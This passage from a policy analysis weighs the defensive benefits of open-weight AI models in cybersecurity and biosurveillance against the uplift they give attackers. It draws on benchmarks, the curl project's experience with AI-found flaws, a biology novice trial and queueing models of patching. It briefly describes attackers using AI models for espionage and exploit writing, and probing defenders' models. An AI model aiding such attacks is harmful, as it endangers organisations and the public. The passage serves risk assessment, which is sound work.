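*CyberSOCEval* is the closest thing to a standard test of this work. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025), who work at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, wrote 609 questions about malware and 588 about published threat reports. For the malware questions, they ran real samples on an isolated computer and gave the model the resulting log. For the others, they gave it pages from 45 reports and asked, for instance, which techniques an attacker had used or which industries the attacker might target. Each question could have several correct answers, and a model scored only if it chose all of them and nothing else.

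The models got 23 to 34% of the malware questions right and 43 to 53% of those on threat reports. Random guessing would have scored under 2% on either set. Models that reason at length before answering gained less from it than they do in mathematics or coding. The group suggested that this was because developers had not trained them on security analysis.

The test covered 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, so the scores do not establish how well GLM-5.2 or its successors would do. It also leaves out triage and incident response, the tasks that mattered most at Hugging Face. Deason and colleagues postponed testing these, partly because analysts disagree about which threats to deal with first. They warn that a score does not predict accuracy inside a particular organisation, where the logs and the likely attackers may be quite different. They also used Meta's own Llama models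 to draft the questions, which may have helped Llama models answer them.

Specialised open models show more clearly what an organisation can do by tuning a published model. Cisco's Foundation-Sec series starts from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and adds training on security text. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares the newest version with larger general models on CTIBench, a set of threat-intelligence tests. These include knowledge questions and a task in which the model traces a reported vulnerability to its underlying cause.

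| Open-weight model | Parameters | Knowledge questions | Tracing causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 8 billion | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 60.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 120 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% |

These are the developer's own figures, and two multiple-choice or classification tasks cover only a small part of an analyst's work. If the figures hold up, a small hospital that could not run GLM-5.2 could get similar help with these tasks from a model a fifteenth the size of gpt-oss-120B. That free model would also raise the baseline for larger releases, since a new general model that only matched gpt-oss-120B would score 2.3 points higher than it on the knowledge questions and do worse at tracing causes.

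An assessor looking back at Llama 3.1 could fairly count Foundation-Sec among its defensive uses, because Cisco could build it only after Meta had published Llama's weights. But if Meta had kept Llama closed, Cisco might have started from another company's open model, so Llama gets credit only for any improvement in quality or time saved compared with using that model.

Small models are also limited in how long a log they can handle. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) tested its models on *CyberSOCEval* but skipped the malware questions, because it had trained them on texts of at most 8,000 tokens. The full prompts ran to 128,000 tokens and the shortened ones to about 32,000. Deason and colleagues found that models did as well on the shortened logs, which helps mid-sized models, but even the shortened prompts were too long for these small ones.

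Evidence of time saved in real security teams is much thinner. Deason and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Openime Oniagbi, who found that in a simulated setting, language-model agents made the first round of alert triage significantly faster and reduced analysts' mental load. He concluded that the agents worked best as assistants to a person. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) mentions that security teams were piloting Foundation-Sec to automate parts of triage, but gives no figure for hours saved. It does report that the model was over 10% better than the untuned Llama at identifying attackers' techniques in reports.

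A useful trial would replay a recorded intrusion that the organisers already fully understand. Three teams of analysts would get the same logs, one working with the new open-weight model, one with the best older open model and one with a closed model under vetted access. The organisers would record how long each team took to find the point of entry, what share of the stolen credentials it listed, and how many decoys it mistook for real damage. Speed alone would be a poor measure, since a team that finishes in an hour but finds only a quarter of the stolen credentials has left the intruder a way back in. Hugging Face's logs would suit this trial well if the company could share them safely.

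### What attackers gain from the same skills

Attackers also have a lot of text to read. A gang that copies a company's files has to find the contracts, passwords or embarrassing emails worth demanding money for. According to AgentLair (2026), the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed had Claude sort the stolen data by intelligence value and do 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude is a closed model, but the campaign shows that attackers want this help, and an open-weight model would let them have it without a provider monitoring them.

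Attackers can also study the defenders' tools. If a security team sorts its alerts with a public model, an attacker can test malware and decoys against a copy of it, as with Grover's fake-news detector. The team can make this harder by tuning the model on its own data and keeping the tuned version private, which it can do only because it has the weights.

Still, the balance here looks better for defenders than it does in vulnerability discovery. A flaw is equally useful to whoever finds it first, and a model that finds more flaws gives attackers new ways into a network. Skill at reading logs helps whoever has the logs, usually the network's owner, and an attacker benefits from similar skill only after breaking in. An assessor can reasonably deduct much less for attackers' use of a model's analytical skills than for their use of the same model to write exploits.

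But nobody can release a large general model's analytical skills without its other capabilities, so criminals could download the same GLM-5.2 file that Hugging Face's responders would have downloaded. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that criminals could run the model privately on eight specialised chips, and thought its release had removed the main obstacle to attackers using AI agents in earnest. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios he expected attackers to use agents at first to make their existing operations cheaper and quicker (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026).

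A small security model comes closer to a release that mostly helps defenders, since it can read threat reports but isn't much use for a long attack. But even Foundation-Sec's developers describe using it to simulate how attackers behave. An assessor should test that ability directly rather than assume from the model's name that only security teams will want it.

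## Measuring help with biosurveillance

Biosurveillance is the routine search for early signs of a disease outbreak. Like security teams reviewing logs, health officials have more data than they can read, and only a few records matter. A model might help them notice an outbreak sooner. Whether that prevents any illness depends on where the data came from, how long it took to arrive and how officials respond.

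Officials collect samples, often from sewage or patients, and test them for the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. They also watch news stories, official bulletins and clinical records for reports of unusual illness.

Most sample testing uses PCR, which looks for one known genetic sequence. SecureBio's *Metagenomics* compares it to searching a document for a particular word, and calls such methods the gold standard for quick, cheap monitoring of known targets. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads whatever genetic fragments are in the sample, so it can pick up a virus that nobody thought to test for. Somebody then has to identify an enormous number of fragments, and a model might be able to do that.

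### Identifying fragments from wastewater

METAGENE-1 is an open-weight model built for biosurveillance. Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues (2025), in *METAGENE-1*, trained its 7 billion parameters on genetic fragments from American sewage, totalling more than 1.5 trillion letters. They then gave it 1,600 labelled examples and tested whether it could tell fragments of viruses that infect people from other fragments. On a scale where 100 is perfect and zero is no better than chance, it averaged 93.0, compared with 87.9 for the best of four other genomic models.

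The comparison leaves out the older methods. The group labelled a fragment as a human virus if Kraken 2, a standard program that matches fragments against known genomes, found a match and the fragment also lined up with a virus in a public database. A model with a perfect score would only have reproduced those tools' results.

Kraken 2 could not identify 41% of the fragments in the training data, and a model that could interpret those would add something new. The group came closest to testing this when it had METAGENE-1 separate 5,000 wastewater fragments from 5,000 stretches of human DNA, mouse DNA or random letters. The F1 scores were 0.91 to 0.94, so the model misclassified roughly 6 to 10 of every 100 sequences. None of the comparison sequences came from a new virus, and the wastewater fragments came from the model's training data.

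The Nucleic Acid Observatory, the research group that supplied the sewage data, reads about a billion pairs of fragments from each sample in CASPER, a network of American laboratories and sampling sites. At that scale, even a detector that wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000 would produce 100,000 false alarms per sample.

The CASPER network gives some idea of what a working biosurveillance system uses. It took samples from twenty cities in October 2025, according to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *CASPER*. It raises alerts by matching fragments to known pathogens and by looking for signs of genetic engineering. The second method once detected an engineered but harmless virus sequence from vaccine development at one of the sites. Neither *CASPER* nor the group's March 2026 update mentions METAGENE-1.

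That update (SecureBio, 2026) does describe a use for general models. Frontier models now do the first review of flagged fragments, using reference tools and written criteria, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%. This is good evidence that a capable model helps, but not that anyone needed an open-weight one, because SecureBio does not name the models or report any refusals. SecureBio also publishes its sequencing data, so privacy would not stop it from using a hosted service.

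When deciding to publish the weights, METAGENE-1's developers weighed the model's defensive use in pandemic preparedness against the danger that someone might use it to design harmful DNA. They judged the added risk to be minimal because other open genomic models were as large, and theirs handled only short fragments and could not take complex written instructions. They also promised to evaluate more capable successors before publishing them.

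METAGENE-1's developers base their argument on how they built the model rather than on a test of misuse, and outsiders can change what a model is good at. NTIA quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that less than a month after the release of Evo, an earlier open genomic model, somebody had retrained it on data about a class of viruses that infect people. The developers' comparison with existing models is stronger, but it applies to benefits too. METAGENE-1's added benefit over those models is about five points on a test of fragment sorting, and its developers report no outbreak that it helped anyone find.

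### Reading reports of outbreaks

Language models are better suited to reading news and official reports. Boston University runs BEACON, a free website that publishes reports on outbreaks around the world. The university's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool Powered by AI* explains that HealthMap, an older database at Boston Children's Hospital, collects signals from the web and passes them to BEACON's language model, which translates them and ranks them by priority.

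The model is PandemIQ Llama. Kennedy (2026) announced in *Sharing open-source use of PandemIQ Llama LLM code* that its weights are now public. Yang, Talaei and colleagues describe in *PandemIQ Llama* how they further trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 509,000 documents, mostly scientific papers but also some from health agencies. They tested the resulting model on 1,508 outbreak reports, asking 30 questions about each, such as which disease was involved and how many people were ill.

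| Model | Weights | Preparation for the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandemIQ Llama | Open | Health documents, then the task itself | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | Tailored instructions only | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Open | The task itself | 77.4% |
| BLOOM | Open | The task itself | 75.1% |

GPT-4o had no training on the task and is now an old model, so the result does not show that a small open-weight model beats current hosted ones. PandemIQ Llama was also much weaker at stating where an outbreak was, giving the right standard code for the country, state or city only 56% of the time, though GPT-4o did no better.

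The table helps an assessor judge how much of the gain to credit to Llama 3.1. BLOOM, an older open-weight model, scored only 2.3 points lower than Llama after training on the same task, although that figure comes from a separate study. Training on the health documents added another 8.7 points. Boston University could probably have trained BLOOM or another model on them, so most of the gain is due to the university's work rather than Meta's release.

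BEACON has been in operation since April 2025. In its first year it published 2,169 reports, and more than 100 government and international health organisations used it, according to BEACON (2026). Since November 2025 its reports have also gone into the World Health Organization's system for monitoring public sources. The model extracts details and writes first drafts, and human analysts verify every signal. Nearly half of its reports start with a tip from its analysts, partners or the public rather than with the web search.

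BEACON says the model has "significantly reduced" the time needed to extract information, but it gives no figure and does not report how much sooner officials learned of any outbreak. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* reports that EPIWATCH, a similar service from the University of New South Wales, uses custom models built on OpenAI's technology, so a hosted substitute also exists.

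Open weights may matter more for clinical records, which hospitals often cannot send elsewhere. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* describes the weaknesses of older software that searches doctors' notes for symptoms. Keyword rules miss everyday expressions and mishandle negation, so a note that says "no vomiting" may count as a case of vomiting. Other methods need large sets of notes that experts have labelled by hand. A hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could avoid both problems and keep the records private. To credit a release with this benefit, an assessor would need to find hospitals that use the model this way and a health department that receives the results.

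### Samples, laboratories and staff

Better analysis cannot make up for samples that nobody took. The US national wastewater system covered about 45% of the population in 2024, and a typical site reported at most two samples a week (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026, *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*). Laboratories tested more than two-thirds of the samples with modern forms of PCR. The median time from collection to upload was seven days. Laboratories usually tested a sample within two or three days, and uploading the result took about four more.

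A model that identified every fragment instantly would save little of that week. Most health departments were still uploading results by hand, and Mark-Carew and colleagues credit automatic submission with shortening the delay. Ordinary file-transfer software might therefore save more days than a genomic model. Even SecureBio, which sequences samples and has automated much of the analysis, took seven days in its fastest case, a measles detection in March 2026. It hopes to reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment.

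Money for sequencing also limits how much a model can help, since it cannot recognise a virus whose fragments the laboratory never read. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes a method for estimating how much sequencing a laboratory must pay for to find a pathogen at a given stage of an outbreak. The first time the CASPER network detected measles, it picked up a single case among more than a million people. SecureBio says it doesn't know how many cases the network has missed.

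A simple formula separates the parts of the problem that a model can change from those it cannot. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, estimate the number of infections when a system raises the alarm as

d × R^g / p.

Here d is the number of detected cases needed to trigger the alarm, R is the average number of people each case infects, p is the chance that the system tests an infected person, and g is the delay before the alarm, measured in generations. A generation is the time from one infection to the next one it causes. Faster analysis reduces g, and better detection might allow a lower d, but p depends on how many people the samples cover. If each case infects two others, doubling p halves the number of infections at the alarm. Analysis would have to be a whole generation faster, often several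 days, to achieve the same reduction.

The group used its full simulation to test whether better monitoring would have caught Covid-19 sooner in Wuhan. Testing hospital patients for whole families of viruses would have detected the outbreak about three days earlier, at roughly 2,300 cases instead of 3,400. Wastewater testing would have caught it later than doctors did, partly because each treatment plant served so many people that the virus would have been hard to detect. The group found much larger gains for diseases that spread for a long time without obvious symptoms, so an assessor should not apply a single figure for days gained to every disease.

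Officials then have to decide how to respond. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI scan flags an unfamiliar respiratory virus in sewage from three large cities. The centre warns that without response plans and trained staff, such a system may become "an expensive data generator". Liu, Lee and colleagues likewise found that early detection helps only if a coordinated response follows.

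### What earlier detection is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that cases double every four days and a new surveillance system detects an outbreak 12 days earlier than hospitals would. Twelve days is three doublings, so the outbreak is one eighth as large at detection, a reduction of 87.5%. If only 20% of outbreaks pass through the sites the system samples, and it does nothing for the rest, the average reduction across all outbreaks is 20% of 87.5%, or 17.5%.

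Only the days of warning that the model adds to existing methods count, and those methods may account for most of the 12 days. If PCR tests and web monitoring at the same sites would have given nine days' warning without the model, the model adds three. Three more days of warning reduce the number of cases at detection by about 41% where the system has samples, and by 8% on average. If the model only saves half a day of reviewing fragments, the average reduction is under 2%.

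Delays in responding can cancel some of the benefit of earlier detection. If sewage monitoring detects an outbreak 12 days before hospitals do, but officials wait ten days to confirm a sewage signal and respond to hospital cases within two, they lose eight of the 12 days.

An assessor can use past records to measure how many days sooner a new model helps detect outbreaks. SecureBio has published 1.3 trillion sequencing reads, and BEACON has more than a year of dated reports. Testers could run such records in date order through the existing tools, then through the same tools with the new model added. They would allow both set-ups the same number of false alarms and compare the dates on which each flagged outbreaks that officials later confirmed. The records should postdate the model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcomes.

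The assessor also has to separate natural outbreaks from deliberate ones. Earlier warning of a natural epidemic is a benefit, but it does not reduce the danger of a biological attack, so the rule against offsetting one threat with another applies. Only the expected help with deliberate outbreaks should be weighed against the uplift to attackers. Planners choose sampling sites with natural outbreaks in mind, and an attack might not follow the same pattern.

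### Fast attacks and slow defence

If Dario Amodei was right in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic that a biological attack could be quick while defence takes years, earlier warning does little to offset the attacker's advantage in speed.

Amodei's point about defence is strong for vaccines. Developers had the first Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year, but making and delivering enough for the world took much longer, which is why Amodei calls the work "operational". If a vaccine takes 300 days to arrive, a warning 12 days earlier shortens the wait by 4%. But within days, officials can isolate patients, trace their contacts and advise people to stay at home, and Liu, Lee and colleagues found that earlier lockdowns could have delayed Covid-19 cases and deaths. Early detection makes these measures more effective, and delaying infections gives hospitals and vaccine makers more time. Early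 detection would not, however, remove the threat the way a patch removes a software flaw.

The claim about attack is a forecast about "sufficiently capable" models, and it is harder to test. In 2024 NTIA concluded that no model, open or closed, offered help with biological and similar weapons beyond what was already on the internet. It also noted that designing a weapon may not be the hardest part, because making it still takes expertise and equipment.

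Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested some of that physical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

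Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also got further through the steps of most tasks before giving up or running out of time. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

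So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models may therefore still have helped, though the pooled estimate makes a very large effect unlikely for these people and these models.

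The trial is much weaker evidence about newer models. Participants mostly used systems from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last 12 of 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology models have since reduced errors in the kind of sequence analysis that the trial's models often got wrong. People have also become more used to working with AI, while the trial's participants had only four hours of training and no special software. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. They also studied novices, not trained biologists who could spot a model's mistakes.

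The trial also used a different baseline from the one an assessor needs now, because it compared AI with the internet alone. A new trial could give the comparison group the best open-weight model already available. Neither Amodei's forecast nor a trial of old models can replace the pre-release testing he proposed.

NTIA's three benefits do not include biological defence, partly because METAGENE-1 and BEACON both appeared after its report. But the open models that developers have since built for biosurveillance are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and health agencies can already download them. The developer of a much larger general model would have to show that its model finds outbreaks sooner than these small ones, or than the hosted models that other groups already use. Until someone runs that comparison, an assessor has little reason to subtract anything for biosurveillance from the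 risk of a biological attack.

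## Allowing for when defenders adopt the model

The adoption lag is the time from a model's release until defenders' use of it protects something. Defenders who use a model to find a weakness are no safer until they fix it. Benchmarks don't capture this lag because they measure how well a model works for people who are already using it, and almost nobody is using a model to protect anything on the day it comes out. Attackers may have the model's help throughout the lag.

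To estimate the lag for software flaws, an assessor can follow one flaw from the model's download to the flaw's repair. Somebody has to run the model, and the organisation has to trust it enough to act on its findings. Staff then decide which findings are real, somebody writes and publishes a fix, and every owner of the software has to install it. The assessor can count a defensive benefit only once the fix is installed, and only if no attacker has used the flaw by then.

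### Running and approving the model

Searching for flaws costs money even when the weights are free. Max Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits, Fernholz reported, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million on a Linux kernel scan that found 948 potential issues, about $1,270 each. Both used closed models. An open-weight model might do the work for less, but its user also has to pay for chips and for someone who can run them.

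The organisation then has to decide whether it can rely on the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, AI tools have no standard quality-assurance methods, which makes it difficult for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors where reliability is essential. Attackers don't have this constraint, because a criminal whose model writes a faulty exploit usually loses an hour and tries again, whereas a model's faulty repair to a hospital's booking system may cause patients to miss treatment.

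*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds legal uncertainty as a cause of delay. An organisation may put off adopting AI when the rules are unclear, for fear that a regulator will later find it in breach. An agreed quality test that a hospital could point to would let defenders adopt sooner and wouldn't help attackers, so governments could remove part of this delay without changing the model.

Surveys give little idea of how long approval takes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. The other 63% may be waiting until they have such a process, or using the tools unchecked. KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* reports that HackerOne, a platform through which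 outside researchers report flaws to software makers, surveyed hackers in the summer of 2025 and found that nearly 60% were using AI, learning it or learning to audit AI systems. Neither survey measured how many security teams run a model of their own. According to Commey, nobody has yet measured the time from getting a model to having validated, deployed protection.

An organisation that is ready can adopt a model quickly. Hugging Face was using GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in it had suffered about a month after Z.AI published the model. But it already employed people who run open models, and reading logs doesn't depend on others installing a patch.

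### Triage at curl

The best-documented delay comes after somebody has found a flaw. curl is an open-source program that transfers data over the internet and is used in cars and medical devices, among other things. Outsiders send reports of possible flaws to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, and a small team of maintainers, who have to decide which ones are real.

In 2025 the curl team received 185 reports, and fewer than 5% described real security problems. Another 20 arrived in the first weeks of 2026, none of which described a vulnerability, and curl stopped paying for reports, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Then the reports improved. By April they were arriving once a day, compared with once every 50 hours in 2025, and 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, as Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* reported. Another 30%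 described ordinary bugs. In the first three months of 2026, the team found and fixed more vulnerabilities than in either of the previous two years.

This was a gain for defenders, and curl's team did not have to run a model because outsiders did much of the searching. But someone still has to read every report. In his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg put the work at hours to days per report. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick, but the reports rarely include a fix.

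For several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report takes four hours, ten a day make 280 hours of work a week, which is full-time work for seven people. Some of curl's maintainers do this work on evenings and weekends. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that he most needs paying customers, so that he can pay people to spend more time on curl.

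Stenberg (2026) argued in *ignore the slop* that he can't shorten the queue by ignoring reports written with AI, because most of them are now accurate. Instead, since October 26 the curl team has asked researchers to post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept only the serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) blamed the change entirely on the flood of reports and wrote, "We aim to not drown." Attackers can now read about the minor flaws before curl has fixed them.

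On November 5, curl received a single e-mail from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for flaws. It listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that many of the findings came with a suggested patch. Even so, he posted them over several days to avoid overloading the team, and the maintainers have grown stricter about what they call a vulnerability.

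Researchers often don't say which model they used, and reports improved after better closed models were released, so curl's experience doesn't show how much an open-weight release would add. Extra findings there would join a queue that is already too long. The same is probably true elsewhere, since the maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, git and Python, told Stenberg that they see the same trend. The credit for a new model therefore depends on how many more reports maintainers can handle.

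### From a written fix to an installed one

Even after a flaw is confirmed, the fix may not ship until the next version of the software. On June 12 curl had 18 vulnerabilities to announce with its next release, up from 13 a week earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. In October the team moved a release up by a few weeks because of one serious flaw and included fixes for 21 others, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

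After a software maker releases a fix, every owner has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a government survey in which only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone argue that writing fixes is rarely the bottleneck. Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, says that software makers met its deadline, normally 90 days, for fixing 96.9% of the flaws it reported.

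Many large attacks succeeded after a fix was available. WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, about two months after Microsoft published a patch. That year the credit agency Equifax learned of a flaw in software it used and patched most of its systems within days, but overlooked one old application. Intruders began attacking through that application 68 days after the flaw was announced and took records on about 148 million Americans.

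Owners may also have to wait for a device's maker to supply an update. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix, but owners of industrial controllers or firewalls that contained OpenSSL needed the maker of each device to test the fix and send it out. That took weeks, and it never happened if the maker had gone out of business.

Attackers can be much quicker. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, first ran code on a victim's system in under four hours, and broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries. A business that aims to install updates within two weeks allows itself more than 84 times as long. This campaign was unusually fast, though, so it is a poor guide to the average.

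A published fix also helps attackers who study it. Either Murphy or Stone used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public description of each flaw and the software's change history to turn several serious flaws into working exploits within hours. A model that helps a software maker publish 50 more fixes therefore protects the customers who install them and gives attackers 50 more leads against those who don't.

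### Organisations that lag behind

Murphy and Stone think most research on the offence-defence balance overlooks "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches late. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra spending by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, because a fixed system has a limited number of flaws and a defender who spends enough can find them all. Their result assumes that the defender spends enough, and many companies don't.

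Such companies have mostly escaped because skilled attackers did not have time to attack every target. Murphy and Stone expect AI to change this by making each extra attack cheaper and letting less skilled people carry one out. AI may also hide the habits, such as working hours and reused code, that investigators use to trace an attacker. The defensive help arrives slowly. A lagging company benefits indirectly when its suppliers use AI to improve their products. But to use AI to inventory its own computers or watch its own network, it has to fit the tool to systems that no other company has, which may take months or years. An accurate inventory might have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. Years before the break-in, an audit had recommended an inventory and automated patching, but Equifax had not followed the advice.

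A company might reasonably prefer to wait, since a break-in may cost it less than years of better security. Murphy and Stone reply that if many companies are attacked at once, there won't be enough specialists to help them all. They add that much of the damage falls on customers and the public. An assessor has to count harm to everyone, including people whose data a company chose not to protect.

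Murphy and Stone have better evidence about which defenders lag than about what will happen to them. The forecast of many more attacks dates from 2025, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it was still unknown in February 2026 how AI affects the number of attacks, partly because better detection could also explain a rise. Murphy and Stone also expect defenders to gain in the long run, because AI will review new code before anyone uses it. But even if attacks increase less than they fear, a company that takes months to install a patch will benefit little from a model that finds flaws in an afternoon.

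An assessor should estimate the effect on early and late adopters separately. Suppose 100 hospitals suffer ten break-ins a year, two of them at the 20 hospitals with good security teams and eight at the rest. If a release halves break-ins at the 20 hospitals, it prevents one. If it also raises break-ins at the others by a quarter, it adds two, and the total rises to 11. A study of only the 20 hospitals would find that break-ins fell by half, even though the total rose.

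### When discovery outruns repair

Several researchers have modelled software flaws as a queue, which flaws join when defenders find them and leave when staff fix them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, writes the change in the backlog B as

dB/dt = a − min(B, μ),

where a is the number of real flaws that arrive in each period and μ is the most that staff can fix. If a company receives four a month and can fix six, it keeps up. If a new model doubles the arrivals to eight, the backlog grows by two every month, and the extra discoveries above six protect nobody until the company hires more people or automates some of the repairs.

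Overload also makes triage worse, because dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones when staff have more reports than they can assess. But the overload may be temporary. If programmers introduce new flaws more slowly than staff can repair them, a burst of discovery uses up the old flaws and the number of reports eventually falls. An assessor therefore needs to know how many old flaws a program is likely to contain as well as how quickly its maintainers work.

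Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with discovery running at eight times its normal speed. Doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 and a risk score of 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% left a backlog of 0.88 and a risk score of 0.83. Faghani claims in the abstract that separating systems can work better than faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, but faster repair did better in this simulation, which used a network of that kind.

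Cosandal and colleagues add the attackers to the queue. In their main model, every unpatched flaw draws attackers, who draw others. The average number of times that attackers exploit a flaw before the patch stays finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ,

where κ is the growth rate of the attacker population, δ is the rate at which defenders discover flaws, μ is the rate at which they can patch them, and γ is the rate at which new flaws appear. The difference μ − γ is the defenders' spare capacity.

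In their example, κ is 0.15, δ is 0.25 and spare capacity is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. By their formula, doubling discovery alone lowers the average to 16, while doubling the patching rate alone, from 1 to 2, lowers it to 5 because spare capacity rises sixfold. If κ rises above 0.20, the average becomes infinite unless defenders also patch faster, no matter how fast they find flaws. A release that speeds up discovery for both sides but leaves maintainers with the same number of hours could have this effect.

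Faster patching is not always enough either. When Cosandal and colleagues doubled the AI help on both sides, κ rose to 0.55, above the defenders' discovery rate of 0.50, even though the defenders now had plenty of spare patching capacity. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) likewise warns that equal adoption of AI by attackers and defenders can raise the rate of break-ins.

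The numbers in these examples are invented. An infinite average comes from a few flaws that go unnoticed for a very long time, not from attackers exploiting every flaw endlessly. In a variant where attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages, the average stays finite. The models are more useful for deciding what an assessor should measure, above all the maintainers' spare capacity, than for predicting how many attacks will follow a release.

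### How many flaws defenders have to patch

Simple counting gives another check. Suppose that attackers would find ten usable flaws in a hospital's software without the release and 60 with it. With the model's help, the hospital patches a share p of its flaws in time, and it is no more or less likely to patch the flaws that attackers find than any others. Attackers are left with 60 × (1 − p) usable flaws, so the release lowers the hospital's exposure only if

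60 × (1 − p) < 10, which means p > 1 − 10/60, or about 83%.

If the hospital patches half of its 60 flaws in time, attackers have 30 to use. If it patches 80%, they have 12, which is still more than the original 10.

Patching more than 83% of flaws in time is difficult because the process can fail at any step. If the model finds 95% of the flaws, and staff confirm 95% of those, write working fixes for 95% of the confirmed flaws and install 95% of the fixes in time, the hospital has patched only 81% of its flaws.

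The calculation so far favors the release because it assumes the hospital would otherwise have patched none of the ten flaws. If it would have patched five of them anyway, it has to patch about 92% of its flaws after the release to be better off. If it patches the same share with and without the release, its exposure rises sixfold, whatever that share is.

The amount of patching needed depends on the independence assumption. If the software has 200 flaws and the hospital cannot tell which ones attackers will find, it has to patch at least 167. If it could identify the attackers' 60, 51 patches would be enough. The hospital can partly identify them by running the same public model as the attackers, because models tend to find the same flaws. Duplicate reports also show maintainers which flaws to fix first. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* describes curl sometimes getting such reports several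 days in a row.

Some flaws are more dangerous than others, but a simple count weights them equally. An intruder may need only one flaw, so reducing the number of usable flaws from ten to six might barely change the chance of a break-in. An assessor who has severity ratings should run the calculation for serious flaws alone.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give selected defenders the model before the public gets it. This defender-first window works only if those defenders deploy protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey derives the probability that they meet both deadlines.

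Let m be the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and w the length of the window. The probability density for defenders finishing at time t is m × exp(−mt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is exp(−st). Multiplying these and integrating from 0 to w gives

m/(m + s) × (1 − exp(−(m + s)w)).

The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the developer never published. The other factor is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

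Suppose defenders take six months on average, so m = 2 a year, and attackers obtain substitutes at the illustrative rate of 0.95 that Commey uses for sophisticated attackers. A window of half a year then works with probability 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52%. Other values, with the same rate for attackers, give these chances:

| Defenders' average time to deploy | Three-month window | Six-month window | One-year window |
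|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% |
| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% |
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% |

Starting from the 52% case, halving the time to deploy raises the chance to 74%, while doubling the window raises it to only 64%. A developer may therefore do better to spend money on triage and testing at the selected organisations than to postpone the release. In an extreme case of Commey's, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then works only 11% of the time, and a longer one would barely help.

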